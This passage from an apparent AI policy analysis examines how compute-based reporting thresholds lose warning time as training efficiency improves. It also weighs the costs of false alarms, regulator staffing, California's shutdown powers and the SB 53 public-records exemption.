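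The next table gives the threshold's remaining life in months for other values.

| Yearly efficiency factor g | No later gain | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 60 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The warning time depends most on k, the size of the later gain. With k at 5, raising g from 3 to 60, the full range Barnett cites, cuts the warning time from eight months to two. Doubling k to 10, which is well within the range of 5 to 20 that Heim and Koessler cite, eliminates the warning time whatever the value of g.

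To see how the two kinds of warning fit together, suppose a rule requires notice at the planning stage for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If later gains are worth a factor of 5 in compute, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP reaches a capability that would otherwise have taken 10^27 FLOP.

The authority receives notice on January 19, 2027. Training starts on March 6 and internal use on June 2. By October 22, better methods let a second developer reach the same capability with 10^26 FLOP, so that developer does not have to report. It finishes pre-training on 100,000 chips on November 20 and could begin internal use on December 20.

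The authority therefore has 134 days for measures aimed at the first developer, such as testing its model or checking its security. It has about 11 months for measures that work no matter who trains the model, such as repairing vulnerable software in hospitals and power companies. A California law passed by the ordinary route in 2027 would take effect 12 days too late for the second developer.

The authority has to estimate the December 20 date from g and k, both of which are very uncertain, and then allow a generous margin. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would help more than a better forecast. With the same values of g and k, it would cover the capability for 2.7 years.

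### False alarms, staff and powers

A lower threshold or an earlier trigger also produces more notices about harmless models. How much that matters depends on what follows each notice. Reading a compute estimate and telephoning the company might take an official an afternoon, but a compulsory delay is far more expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, so leaving them idle for 90 days would cost $432 million, compared with $278 million for the training run itself. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, but it might also fall behind its competitors.

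Ziosi and colleagues write that officials may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. This is a good argument for requiring undemanding notices early and leaving more burdensome measures for later, since the authority can collect the notices without committing itself to the measures.

Belfield warns that governments caught by surprise may overreact. Zvi considers the halt to Claude Fable 5 an example. He says the supposed flaw amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and that two older models easily found the same weaknesses. He is a firm critic of the decision, and officials may have known more than they said. Still, a government that had tested the model before release would have been better able to judge Amazon's report over a weekend.

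Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 37 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP through 2028. Assuming a full evaluation takes five people 30 working days, testing every model would occupy about 25 of the 37 officials in the EU's unit. A compute figure alone is little help to the unit in choosing which notices to follow up.

California cannot currently order an immediate shutdown of a model, according to UA.News. The recommendations would let it do so, but officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and withdraw the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then have to investigate the incident. Wiblin says the agencies also need money and new staff to set standards, license evaluators and act on the findings, and that hiring should start immediately because it takes time.

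Under California's SB 53, incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. This protects companies' secrets and may encourage franker reports, but it may also make it hard for the public to tell whether officials act on the warnings they receive, or even read them.
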